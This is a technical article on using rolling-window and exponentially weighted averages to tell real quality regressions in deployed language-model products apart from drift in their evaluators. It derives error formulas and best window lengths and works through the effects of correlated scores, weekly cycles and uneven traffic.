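# Rolling-window estimators for detecting shifts in evaluator judgement and deployed model behaviour

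## Score streams, evaluators and rolling windows

A rolling-window estimator is an average of the most recent observations in a sequence, recomputed each time a new one arrives. Economists, forecasters and factory quality engineers have long used such averages to track slow changes in noisy data. Teams that run language-model products now use them too. Each answer from the product receives a score, a dashboard plots the mean of the latest few hundred scores, and someone on call gets an alert when the mean drops.

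A drop in the rolling average may mean that the product has become worse, that whoever scores its answers has become stricter, or that nothing has changed and the latest few hundred answers happened to include more failures than usual. The average alone can't show which explanation is correct. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes two serious mistakes a team can make as a result. It can roll back a healthy product, or it can blame the scorer and ship a real regression. In Li's setting, the scorer is a language model that the team reaches through another company's API, and that company can replace the model or change its instructions without notice.

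### What a score is made of

A score stream is a sequence of scores or pass/fail results in time order. The evaluator, which assigns the scores, may be a human rater or a model judge, meaning a language model that scores another system's output.

Write the score at position $t$ as

$$x_t = \mu_t + \text{noise}_t$$

where $\mu_t$ is the level, the score that the process would give on average at that moment, and the noise is whatever pushes an individual score above or below it. For pass/fail results, count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The level is then the pass rate. Nobody observes $\mu_t$ directly, and with pass/fail data the noise is never small: if the pass rate is 0.80, every single result misses the level, either by 0.20 (a pass) or by 0.80 in the other direction (a failure).

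A regime is a stretch of time over which the process that produces the scores stays the same, and a change is a move from one regime to another. The process includes the incoming cases as well as the system and the evaluator. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. The relation between the measurements and the weather has not changed, but the model now receives cases that were rare in its training data, and its accuracy may fall. A support assistant that suddenly gets harder questions is in a similar position.

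A regime change can also leave the level unchanged. If a product improves by exactly as much as its judge becomes stricter, $\mu_t$ stays the same and no average of the scores will show either change.

### Three averages of the same ten results

Take ten results in order: pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass, fail, pass, fail. The table gives three running averages of them.

| Position | Score | Expanding mean | Rolling mean, W = 4 | Exponential weighting, α = 0.4 |
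|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | – | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

The expanding mean is the average of all results so far. After ten results it is 7/10, or 0.70. It weights every observation equally, however old, which is ideal while the level stays constant but misleading once it shifts. *What are Moving Average or Smoothing Techniques?*, a page in the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, illustrates this with ten years of a computer maker's rising income, where the overall mean is above the figures for the first four years and below those for the last six.

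The rolling mean uses only the latest $W$ observations, where $W$ is the window length:

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t + x_{t-1} + \cdots + x_{t-W+1}}{W}$$

With $W = 4$, the value after the tenth result is (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.50. At each step one score enters the window and one leaves, so the average can change because of the score that leaves. Results 6 and 7 are both passes. The sixth keeps the rolling mean at 0.75, because a pass replaces a pass. The seventh raises it to 1.00, because the failure at position 3 drops out of the window. Someone watching the dashboard would see a jump of 25 percentage points and might wrongly look for its cause in the seventh answer.

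Exponential weighting avoids that abrupt exit. It keeps a running level and moves it part of the way towards each new score:

$$\ell_t = \alpha x_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and the calculation needs a starting value, in this case the first score. After the ninth result the level is 0.741, so after the failure at position 10 it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.741 = 0.44. Expanding the formula, as Weisstein does in *Exponential Smoothing*, shows that a score $j$ steps old has weight $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$. For $\alpha = 0.4$ the weights are 0.40, 0.24, 0.144 and so on, each 40% smaller than the last but never zero.

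The $\alpha$ of 0.4 was chosen to match a rolling window of 4 in the average age of the data. *Forecasting with moving averages* (Nau, 2014) uses this age to compare the two methods, counting the newest score as one period old. The average age is $(W+1)/2$ for a rolling mean and $1/\alpha$ for exponential weighting, so both come to 2.5 periods here. (A window of 9 matches an $\alpha$ of 0.2.) The two averages then lag a turn in the data by about the same amount, but exponential weighting is more sensitive to a single odd result because it gives the newest score a weight of 0.40, compared with 0.25 in the rolling mean.

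Ten results are far too few to tell whether the pass rate has fallen at the end of this stream. The rolling mean dropped from 0.75 to 0.50 in one step, but if the true pass rate were 0.80 throughout and the results were independent, any given run of four would contain two or more failures about 18% of the time. A longer window would give a steadier estimate but would be slower to follow a real fall. The discussion of window length gives the error formulas that quantify this tradeoff.

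### Estimating, forecasting and deciding

People use a rolling mean to estimate the current level, $\mu_t$, to forecast the next score, $x_{t+1}$, or to make a yes-or-no decision about whether the level has changed. They do not always notice when they switch from one use to another.

Estimating and forecasting are easy to confuse because the simplest models give the same number for both. Weisstein defines the smoothed level as the current estimate of a baseline that varies over time, then uses it as the forecast for the next step. Nau explicitly orders the two steps, first estimating a local mean and then using it as a forecast. Only the second step assumes that the level will stay where it is, and when the level moves, the forecast becomes less accurate. In NIST's *Forecasting with Single Exponential Smoothing*, a series climbs from 6.4 to 22.4 over ten points, and with $\alpha = 0.3$ the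 forecast for the last point is 15.4.

The difference between estimating the current level and forecasting is even clearer when the level shifts back and forth. Suppose an assistant gets harder questions at weekends. On Sunday evening, a short window of weekend scores gives the best estimate of its current pass rate. But that window is about the worst available for forecasting Monday's scores, and a longer one that includes the previous working week would do better.

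A rolling mean over the latest $W$ scores describes the level roughly $W/2$ observations ago rather than the current level. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) makes this point about rolling estimates computed in real time. An analyst looking back at last month can largely remove the delay by centring the window on the day in question, but a team watching a live stream can't do this because the later scores don't exist yet.

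Unlike estimating or forecasting, deciding requires something to compare the average with and a threshold for the difference, and it has its own kinds of error. Estimates and forecasts are usually judged by how far off they are on average. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) grades a change detector by combining the share of real changes it catches, its false alarms and its delay. The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a monitor alarms within a stated horizon when nothing has changed, and it is harder to control when someone checks the dashboard after every score.

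The window length needed depends on the size of the fall. After a large fall, a short window soon contains only new scores and gives a usable estimate of the new level. If the fall is small, the same window may be too short to show whether it happened, because chance often produces dips of that size. Detecting a small fall requires many more scores from after the suspected change and a well-measured level from before it.

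A forecaster can be right to conclude that a change is real and still forecast more accurately by ignoring it. *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) explains why. If the forecaster discards everything from before the change, the remaining scores all come from the current regime, but there are few of them and their mean is noisy. Keeping the old scores makes the mean slightly biased but much less noisy. If the change is small enough, keeping them gives the more accurate forecast, so the two forecasts are equally accurate at some size of change greater than zero.

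Boot and Pick build a test around that size. In the simplest case, where the forecaster knows the date of the change, both their test and the classical one measure the difference between "before" and "after" in standard errors, the typical size of the chance error in such a difference. At the conventional 5% level, the classical test declares a change when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but the difference has to exceed about 2.65 to conclude that dropping the old data will improve the forecast. Between those two values, there is decent evidence of a change but not enough to justify forecasting differently. A monitoring team may still care a great deal about a change in that range, for instance because it is the first trace of a replaced model judge.

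Conversely, better predictions are not evidence of correct detection. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) object to the habit of crediting a change detector whenever the model attached to it starts to predict better. Many such models retrain after each alarm, and frequent retraining on fresh data tends to improve predictions whether or not the alarms correspond to real changes.

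### Sudden and gradual, announced and unannounced

Suppose a system's pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70. At 0.80, the noise is +0.20 for a pass and −0.80 for a failure, so the variance (the average squared noise) is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 per observation. At 0.70, the variance is 0.21, which is close enough that rough calculations can use 0.16 throughout.

In a sudden change, the underlying pass rate drops from 0.80 to 0.70 between two consecutive observations. This would happen if a provider switched every request to a new version at midnight. In a gradual change, the rate moves over many observations. In the example, it falls by 0.001 per observation for 100 observations, from 0.80 to 0.70.

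Khan and Sadaoui distinguish two forms of gradual change, which they call incremental drift and gradual drift. In incremental drift, the level itself slides through intermediate values, as when a rater becomes a little stricter every day. In gradual drift, the old and new processes run side by side and the new one handles a growing share of cases, as when a company moves its users to a new model one percent at a time. They note that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift, which seems reasonable for a pass/fail stream. If the new process's share of cases grows by one percentage point per observation, the overall pass rate falls by 0.001 per observation, exactly as in the incremental slide. If cases are assigned to the new process at random, the two streams have identical statistics, and telling them apart requires a record of which process handled each case.

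A change is announced if the team knows when it happened, for example from release notes or because the team made it. The team can then compare the scores before that date with the scores after it. When a change is unannounced, a detector has to consider many possible dates, and each additional date raises the chance of a false alarm. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that in real streams the true dates are mostly unavailable even afterwards, so it is often infeasible to check whether an alarm was correct.

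They also argue that how someone divides the stream partly determines what change appears in it. The gradual version of the example shows this. Between the first and second halves of the slide's 100 observations, the average level drops from 0.7745 to 0.7245, a difference of 0.05, although the pass rate fell by 0.10 over the whole slide.

### What to compare the average with

A rolling mean of 0.72 can only be judged good or bad against a reference level. The team measures a fixed baseline once, before monitoring starts. Li's fixed baseline is the judge's usual gap from human labels, computed in advance and then left unchanged. The team recomputes a trailing baseline from recent data, so it moves with the stream. A trailing baseline is typically a slow average that is compared with a fast one.

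Trailing baselines need no maintenance, but they adapt to changes the team has not noticed as well as to those it has accepted. Suppose a rolling mean over 50 scores is compared with a trailing baseline over 500, and the pass rate drops suddenly from 0.80 to 0.70. Ignoring noise, after 50 observations the rolling mean is at 0.70 and the baseline is at 0.79, a gap of 0.09. The gap shrinks to 0.05 after 250 observations and to zero after 500, so the dashboard no longer shows the drop even though the system is still failing 30% of the time instead of 20%. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in a method that compares a fast and a slow average. The slow average has a default horizon of 20,000 steps, and a drift that outlasts it brings both averages to the same level.

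Against a fixed baseline of 0.80, the gap would stay at 0.10 for as long as the problem lasted. However, any error in the original measurement would also persist. If the team set its baseline from a period when scores happened to average 0.83, a healthy system at 0.80 would look 0.03 too low every day until someone remeasured the baseline.

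## How window length trades delay against noise

The comparison of a 50-score rolling mean with a 500-score baseline did not account for noise. At a pass rate of 0.80, chance typically moves the mean of 50 results about 0.057 away from the true rate, which is more than half of the 0.10 drop the team hopes to detect. A mean of 500 results is typically off by only 0.018, but after a shift it takes 500 new results to clear the old ones from the window. A single formula can account for both noise and delay, and the window length that minimises its value depends on how the true rate changes over time.

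### Noise and bias in one formula

If the scores are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $W$ scores has variance $\sigma^2/W$ and standard error $\sigma/\sqrt{W}$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.16$, the standard error is 0.089 for a window of 20, 0.048 for a window of 70 and 0.028 for a window of 200. Halving the standard error requires a window four times as long, which also takes four times as long to fill with scores from a new regime.

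The delay enters as bias. Let $\bar\mu_t$ be the average of the $W$ levels inside the window and $\mu_t$ the current level. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between the rolling mean and the current level, is then

$$E\left[(\bar{x}_t - \mu_t)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + (\bar\mu_t - \mu_t)^2$$

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. The cross term is zero because the noise averages to zero. *Adaptive Derivative Estimation via Stein's Unbiased Risk* (2026) splits the error in the same way for a different task, estimating how fast a noisy signal is changing. It also treats the true signal as fixed and averages only over the noise.

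The bias is zero if the level stays constant across the window. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* says every rolling estimate assumes that nothing changes within a window, though anything may change between windows. A step, a slide and a wandering level each violate this assumption differently.

### After a sudden step

Suppose the level moved by $D$ and $k$ scores have arrived since, with $k$ smaller than $W$. The window holds $k$ new scores and $W-k$ old ones, and each old score is off by $D$ on average. The bias is therefore $(1-k/W)D$, and

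$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \left(1-\frac{k}{W}\right)^2 D^2$$

Once $k$ reaches $W$, only the first term is left. Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derive the same two terms for a forecast, plus a third for the noise in the next observation, which no choice of window can remove. They measure the step in standard deviations of the noise. The step in the running example is small, at 0.10/0.40 or a quarter of a standard deviation, while their numerical examples go up to one standard deviation.

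Twenty observations after the sudden drop of 0.10, a window of 20 contains only new scores, and its squared error of 0.0080 is all noise. A window of 70 still contains 50 scores from before the drop, but its squared error is slightly lower, at 0.0074 (0.0023 from noise and 0.0051 from bias). A window of 200 has almost no noise, but it still gives 90% of its weight to the old level, and its squared error is 0.0089.

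Which window is more accurate depends on how long ago the drop happened. For the first eight observations after it, the window of 200 is more accurate than the window of 70, because both still contain mostly old scores and the longer one is less noisy. From the 9th to the 122nd observation, the window of 70 is more accurate. After that, the window of 200 is more accurate again because enough of the old scores have left it. A team that doesn't know when the drop happened therefore can't tell which length to use.

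After a step change, a rolling mean over $W$ observations moves halfway to the new level in $W/2$ observations, whatever the size of the step. The detection delay can differ from $W/2$ because it also depends on the alarm threshold.

### During a steady slide

Now let the level move by $b$ with every observation. A score that is $i$ steps old is off by $ib$, and the average of $i$ over the window, from 0 to $W-1$, is $(W-1)/2$. The rolling mean is therefore late by $(W-1)/2$ observations and off by $b(W-1)/2$. (The average age of $(W+1)/2$ that Nau uses is one larger because it measures the lag of a forecast for the next period.) For windows of any real length the difference between $W-1$ and $W$ is negligible, so

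$$\text{MSE} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{b^2W^2}{4}$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives $W^3 = 2\sigma^2/b^2$, or

$$W_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{2\sigma^2}{b^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

In the running example, $b$ is 0.001, so $W^3$ is 0.32/0.000001 = 320,000 and the best window is about 68. At the best length, noise always accounts for two thirds of the squared error and bias for one third.

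Because of the cube root, the best window length is fairly insensitive to the slope. If the pass rate slid half as fast, the best window would grow only from 68 to 109. The squared error also changes little with window length. A length of 50 raises it by 9% over the minimum, and a length of 100 raises it by 17%. Nau calls this the flat minimum principle and shows it on a series of 99 observations whose local mean drifts up and down. Windows of 3, 5 and 9 have typical forecast errors of 104, 102 and 104, while the extreme windows of 1 and 19 do clearly worse, at 122 and 118.

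Estimating the slope as well and correcting for it can remove the lag, but it adds noise because the slope is itself a noisy estimate. Fitting a straight line to the last $W$ scores by least squares and taking its right-hand end eliminates the bias but raises the variance to about $4\sigma^2/W$. A line fitted to all 100 observations of the slide has a squared error of 0.0063 at the last one, against 0.0035 for a plain rolling mean over 68. Nau also finds no gain from adding a trend to exponential weighting on his series, where the typical one-step error is 98.9 with the trend and 98.4 without it.

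### When the level wanders

In many streams, the level drifts up for a while and then down again, rather than changing in a single step or sliding in one direction. The usual model is a random walk, in which the level changes at each observation by a random amount with mean zero and variance $q$.

The bias is now random too, so its square has to be averaged over the walk. Each step of the walk separates the current level from all the scores that came before that step. The most recent step affects $W-1$ of the scores in the window, the step before it affects $W-2$, and so on down to 1. Since the steps are independent, their contributions to the variance add up:

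$$\frac{q}{W^2}\left(1^2 + 2^2 + \cdots + (W-1)^2\right) = \frac{q(W-1)(2W-1)}{6W} \approx \frac{qW}{3}$$

The total error and the best window are therefore

$$\text{MSE} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{W} + \frac{qW}{3}, \qquad W_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\frac{3\sigma^2}{q}}$$

and at the best length noise and bias contribute equally.

If the level in the running example typically ends up 0.10 from its start after 100 observations, the variance of 100 steps, $100q$, is $0.10^2$. That makes $q$ 0.0001 and the best window $\sqrt{4800}$, or about 69. The model can only hold over short stretches, because after 10,000 observations the same walk would typically have moved by 1.0, which is impossible for a pass rate.

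The derivation uses only the variance of the steps and the fact that they are uncorrelated, so it also applies to a level that changes in occasional jumps. If the level jumps by 0.10, up or down at random, on average once every 100 observations and otherwise stays constant, $q$ is again 0.01 × 0.10², or 0.0001. The best fixed window, averaged over a long stream, is therefore also 69.

The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in units of the pass rate. The figures for the slide are exact values for its last observation. The approximate formula would give 0.104 for the window of 200, which is too high because the formula assumes the slide has lasted as long as the window, and this slide lasts only 100 observations.

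| Situation | W = 20 | W = 70 | W = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.028 |
| Drop of 0.10, 20 observations ago | 0.089 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Drop of 0.10, 50 observations ago | 0.089 | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Drop of 0.10, 100 observations ago | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.057 |
| End of the slide from 0.80 to 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.059 | 0.080 |
| Random walk with q = 0.0001 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.086 |

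The window of 20 is a poor choice in every row. It reacts fast, but its ordinary error of 0.089 makes a drop of 0.10 hard to see. The window of 70 does best wherever the pass rate is changing, but during quiet stretches, which may be most of the time, its error is 1.7 times that of the window of 200. These figures assume a variance of 0.16 throughout; the exact value at a pass rate of 0.70 would make the noise part of the typical error about 15% larger.

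### Matching an exponential weight to a window

The variance of a weighted average of independent scores is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. For the exponential weights $\alpha(1-\alpha)^j$ that sum is a geometric series:

$$\alpha^2\left(1 + (1-\alpha)^2 + (1-\alpha)^4 + \cdots\right) = \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

A rolling mean has $1/W$ in the same place. Setting the two equal gives

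$$\alpha = \frac{2}{W+1}$$

The same value of $\alpha$ also matches the average age of the data. Jensen (2004) notes in *Forecasting Theory* that matching the noise of the two methods therefore also matches their lag and their bias under a steady trend. For a window of 70, the matching $\alpha$ is 2/71, or 0.028.

Solving for the window instead gives $W = (2-\alpha)/\alpha$, which papers write in different ways. *Anytime Tail Averaging* (2019) writes it as $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma = 1-\alpha$ is the fraction of weight kept at each step. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* uses $(2-\alpha)/\alpha$ as the effective number of observations in its theory but labels its experiments by $1/\alpha$, which is about half as large. An exponential average with a stated window of 35 may therefore be as smooth as a rolling mean over about 70 observations,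 so anyone copying a setting from one system to another should check which convention each system uses.

During a steady slide, the bias of any weighted average is the slope times the average age of its data. Two averages with the same variance and average age therefore have the same error, so exponential weighting has no advantage in this case. For small $\alpha$, the error is about $\sigma^2\alpha/2 + b^2/\alpha^2$, which is smallest at $\alpha = (4b^2/\sigma^2)^{1/3}$. In the running example, this gives an $\alpha$ of 0.029, equivalent to a window of 67. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* arrives at the same cube-root law for a regression with many coefficients.

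The two averages respond differently to a sudden step. After $k$ new observations, the old level has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^k$ in the exponential average and $1-k/W$ in the rolling mean, where $W$ is the window length. For the drop of 0.10, with a window of 70 and the matching $\alpha$, the rolling mean is still 0.050 too high after 35 observations and the exponential average 0.037 too high. The two errors are equal after about 55 observations. After 70, the rolling mean contains no observations from before the step, but the exponential average is still 0.014 too high and approaches the new level ever more slowly. Pesaran and Pick report that exponential weighting always has less bias than a single window after a break, but they compare it with a window that covers the whole sample, not one of equal variance. *Anytime Tail Averaging*, which studies averages taken during numerical optimisation,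 suggests that a sliding window may be preferable when a fast change is followed by a stable stretch. The long tail of the exponential weights explains why.

### Why exponential weights suit a wandering level

According to QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Reverse Engineering a la Muth*, Milton Friedman proposed in 1956 that consumers forecast their income by exponentially weighting past values, and he defended the formula only as plausible. In 1960 John F. Muth worked backwards from the formula to a process for which it would be the best possible forecast, a random walk observed with noise. Each observation has a permanent part, which stays in the level from then on, and a transitory part, which is gone one period later. Muth also showed that the best forecast of such a series for the next period is the best forecast for every later period, because all of them estimate the permanent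 part.

Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, derives exponential weighting from the differences between successive observations. Each difference is one step of the walk plus the new noise minus the old noise. A score that is high by chance therefore raises one difference and lowers the next, while differences further apart are uncorrelated. A series with that pattern of correlation can be written as $\varepsilon_t - \theta\varepsilon_{t-1}$, where the $\varepsilon$ are uncorrelated prediction errors and $\theta$ depends only on the ratio of $q$ to $\sigma^2$. Rearranging this to predict the next observation from the past ones gives weights that shrink by the factor $\theta$ at each step back, which is exponential weighting with $\alpha = 1-\theta$.

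The Kalman filter, a general method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, reaches the same result and also supplies the value of $\alpha$. Let $P$ be the expected squared error of the estimate just before a new score arrives. The filter moves the estimate towards the score by the fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{P}{P+\sigma^2}$$

which is large if the estimate is uncertain and small if the score is noisy. This update reduces the expected squared error to $\alpha\sigma^2$. Then the level takes its next random step and adds $q$ to the uncertainty. Early in a stream, each score removes more uncertainty than the walk adds, so $P$ and $\alpha$ both shrink. Eventually the two effects balance and $\alpha$ stops changing. From that point, the steady state, the filter is exponential weighting. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, gives the solution as a multiple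 of the noise variance, and in the notation used here it is

$$P = \frac{q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q\sigma^2}}{2}$$

For $q = 0.0001$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.16$, $P$ is 0.00405 and $\alpha$ is 0.0247, which matches a window of 80. Shephard also measures how far back the data still count by the age at which a score's weight has fallen to a tenth of the newest score's, which here is 92 observations.

Nau interprets $\alpha$ as the share of each forecast error that the method attributes to a real change in level, rather than to a one-off event. In the running example, the method attributes about 2.5% of the error from a surprising failure to a change in the pass rate.

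The best rolling mean, with a window of 69, has an expected squared error of 0.00457, which is 16% more than the best exponential average's $\alpha\sigma^2$, or 0.00395. When the walk is slow compared with the noise, the exponential error is about $\sigma\sqrt{q}$ and that of the best window is about $2\sigma\sqrt{q}/\sqrt{3}$, so the ratio approaches 1.155. The ratio doesn't change much for faster walks. In QuantEcon's worked example, where the steps have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the filter's $\alpha$ is 0.181. The best rolling window is only 9 observations long, and its squared error is 17% higher than the filter's.

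Increasing the squared error by about 15% increases the typical error by about 7%, in this case from 0.063 to 0.068. The window's length matters more than its shape. Using a window of 200 where 69 would be best raises the squared error by 62%.

If the steps and the noise are normally distributed, no method does better on average than exponential weighting. For a pass/fail stream, or for a level that jumps occasionally, exponential weighting is only the best among averages with fixed weights, and a method that detects a jump and discards the old scores can beat it. Muth's result also assumes that $q$ and $\sigma^2$ stay constant. Shephard's own proposal lets their ratio, and therefore the rate of forgetting, change over time.

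### Correlated scores

Everything so far has assumed that the noise in one score is independent of the noise in the next, but real streams often violate this. For example, one user may ask five similar questions in a row, and a system that fails on the first will probably fail on the others.

Let $r$ be the correlation between the noise in neighbouring scores, and let it fade to $r^2$ two scores apart, $r^3$ three apart and so on. Pairs of scores now contribute to the variance of the mean as well. There are $W-j$ pairs at distance $j$, so

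$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}_t) = \frac{\sigma^2}{W^2}\left(W + 2\sum_{j=1}^{W-1}(W-j)\,r^j\right) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{W}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The approximation holds when the window is much longer than the distance over which the correlation fades. Dividing $W$ by the same factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores whose mean would be equally noisy. The table shows the effective sample size for a window of 70 and the best windows recomputed with the larger variance.

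| r | Variance multiplied by | Effective sample size | Standard error | Best W, slide | Best W, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 70 | 0.048 | 68 | 69 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 47 | 0.059 | 78 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 23 | 0.083 | 99 | 120 |

With a correlation of 0.5, the simple formula gives a standard error of 0.048 when the true value is 0.083. A team that relies on the formula would therefore treat a dip of 0.10 as about two standard errors when it is only about 1.2.

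A change in level also makes neighbouring scores resemble each other, which can inflate $r$ when it is measured on past scores. In a pass/fail stream the effect is small. If half the scores come from a rate of 0.80 and half from 0.70, with independent noise, the apparent correlation is only 0.013. But it stays near that value even between scores that are far apart, so the formula above doesn't describe it.

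Successive readings of a rolling mean are strongly correlated even when the scores are not. With a window of 70, two neighbouring readings share 69 scores, so ten low readings in a row are little more evidence than one. The correlation also shows in Nau's plots, where longer windows produce longer runs of forecast errors with the same sign.

### Bursts that leave the window

A single failure leaving a window of 70 barely moves the rolling mean, but a burst of failures can keep the mean low long after the system recovers. Suppose an outage makes 14 requests in a row fail in a stream that normally passes 80% of the time. About 11 of those would normally have passed, so the rolling mean drops by 0.16, to around 0.64. It stays there for another 56 observations, although the system is healthy again, and then climbs back over the next 14 as the failures leave the window.

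The matching exponential average falls further, dropping by 0.26 by the end of the outage. But it begins to recover at once, and after 56 observations only 0.05 of the dip remains. Nau concludes that the jolt from values leaving a window is probably worse, on the whole, than an overreaction to the newest ones. He also offers a compromise, the tapered average, which gives the newest and oldest scores in the window half the weight of the others, so that an unusual score enters in two stages and leaves in two stages. To soften a burst of 14 such scores, the taper would have to cover many more than one score at each end.

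### Weekly cycles and uneven traffic

A level can rise and fall on a regular schedule, which is neither noise nor the kind of regime change a team cares about. The cycle may come from users, who might ask harder questions at weekends, or from the model itself. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with the model version, settings and prompt fixed. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in the results. The study covers one model on one task, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain, but it shows that fixed conditions don't guarantee a constant level.

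Suppose a system receives ten scored cases a day and passes 82% of them on weekdays and 75% at weekends, which averages 80% over a week. Ignoring noise, the mean over a window of 20 scores, or two days, swings between 82% and 75% every week. A window of 70 scores covers exactly one week, so it always includes five weekdays and two weekend days, and its mean stays at 80%. A longer window can do worse. For example, 100 scores cover ten days, which include two to four weekend days, so the mean moves between 80.6% and 79.2%. A statistics textbook from Macmillan therefore recommends a window as long as the seasonal cycle, which here is a week. The resulting mean measures performance over the whole week, so it doesn't show how the system is doing today.

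This remedy works for a window with a fixed number of scores only while traffic is steady, and traffic often varies. *Chatbot Conversations in Physics Education* (2026) reports daily requests to a course chatbot during September 2024. Early in the month, the small peaks reached only 16 and 19 requests, while the day of the first exam brought 92. If a team had scored every request, a window of 70 scores would have covered more than four days in the quiet period but less than one day on the exam date.

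If the window is counted in days, its noise varies with traffic. With a pass rate of 0.80, the standard error of a one-day mean would have been 0.10 on the day with 16 requests and 0.04 on the day with 92, so a fixed alarm threshold would trigger far more easily on quiet days. A window of several days also needs a rule for weighting them. If 16 cases pass at a rate of 0.80 and 92 at a rate of 0.70, the mean of the two daily rates is 0.75, which gives each day equal weight. The mean over all cases is 0.715, which gives each request equal weight and therefore changes when traffic shifts from one day to the other, even if neither day's pass rate has moved.

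If the level slides at a constant rate per day, as it might while a provider gradually moves users to a new model, the slide formula suggests using a window with more scores but fewer days when traffic is heavier. This is because more cases per day mean a smaller slope per case. With $n$ cases a day, the best number of scores grows in proportion to $n^{2/3}$, and the best number of days shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$. If traffic increases eightfold, the best window contains four times as many scores and covers half as many days.

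## Choosing the window length

The formulas for the best window length depend on the size of a step, the slope of a slide or the variance of a random walk, and a team watching a live stream usually knows none of these. It sometimes knows the date of a change because it released the new version itself. Boot and Pick showed that discarding all earlier scores can still make a forecast less accurate. The error formula also gives the number of old scores worth keeping.

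### Old scores after a known change

Suppose $n$ scores have arrived since the level moved by $D$, and the team averages them together with the last $m$ scores from before the change. The squared error after a sudden step then becomes

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n+m} + \left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^2 D^2$$

The first few old scores help because they reduce the noise straight away, while the squared bias starts from zero and is tiny at first. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best number to keep:

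$$m_{\text{best}} = \frac{\sigma^2 n}{2D^2 n - \sigma^2}$$

This holds if the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, each added old score reduces the error, so the team should keep them all.

Suppose the team in the running example has 20 scores since the sudden drop of 0.10. The formula gives 3.2/0.24, so the team should keep about 13 old scores, which lowers the squared error from 0.0080 to 0.0064. If the drop had been only 0.05, the denominator would be 0.10 − 0.16, which is negative, so the team should keep all the old scores. With a long history, the squared error would then approach $D^2$, or 0.0025, less than a third of the error from using only the 20 new scores.

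With $c = \sigma^2/(2D^2)$, the formula becomes $cn/(n-c)$. For the drop of 0.10, $c$ is 8. The team should keep all the old scores until more than 8 new ones have come in, then 40 of them after 10 new scores, 13 after 20 and about 9 after 100. The number never falls below 8, but the benefit of keeping old scores soon shrinks. Compared with using only new scores, the best choice lowers the squared error by the fraction $c/(2n)$, which is 20% after 20 new scores and 4% after 100.

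Observations from before a break can remain informative in regressions, whether there was one break or several. Pesaran and Timmermann established this general result in 2007, and *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) summarises it in these terms.

Cutting the window off after 13 old scores still discards useful data. The old regime gets 39% of the weight in the average, and all of that weight comes from 13 noisy results. If the history is long, the team can reduce the squared error to 0.0044 by giving 44% of the weight to the mean of the entire history and 56% to the mean of the 20 new scores. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich that proposes optimal weights for past observations.

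All these calculations need $D$, and 20 new scores give a poor estimate of it. Even if the team knew the old level perfectly, its estimate of the drop would have a standard error of 0.089, so a real drop of 0.10 could easily look like 0.01 or 0.19. Under the formula, the team would keep all the old scores if the estimate were 0.01, but only two or three if it were 0.19. The formula is therefore more useful as an argument against discarding old data quickly than as a rule to run on a dashboard.

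### Learning the length from past errors

If the date of the change is unknown as well, the team can test candidate lengths on its past scores. For each candidate $W$, it forecasts each past score as the mean of the previous $W$ scores and records the squared error. It then adopts the $W$ with the smallest average error. According to Li and colleagues, Pesaran and Timmermann proposed two methods, cross-validation of this general kind and combining the forecasts from different windows.

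Comparing window lengths by their past forecast errors takes a very long history on pass/fail data. Suppose the level follows the random walk from the running example, where a window of 70 has a squared error 0.0028 lower than a window of 200. Each forecast is compared with a single pass or failure, whose noise has a variance of 0.16, nearly 60 times that difference. Much of the noise cancels because both windows forecast the same result, but it would still take about 1,400 past forecasts for the difference to reach two standard errors. By then, the stream may have started to change at a different pace.

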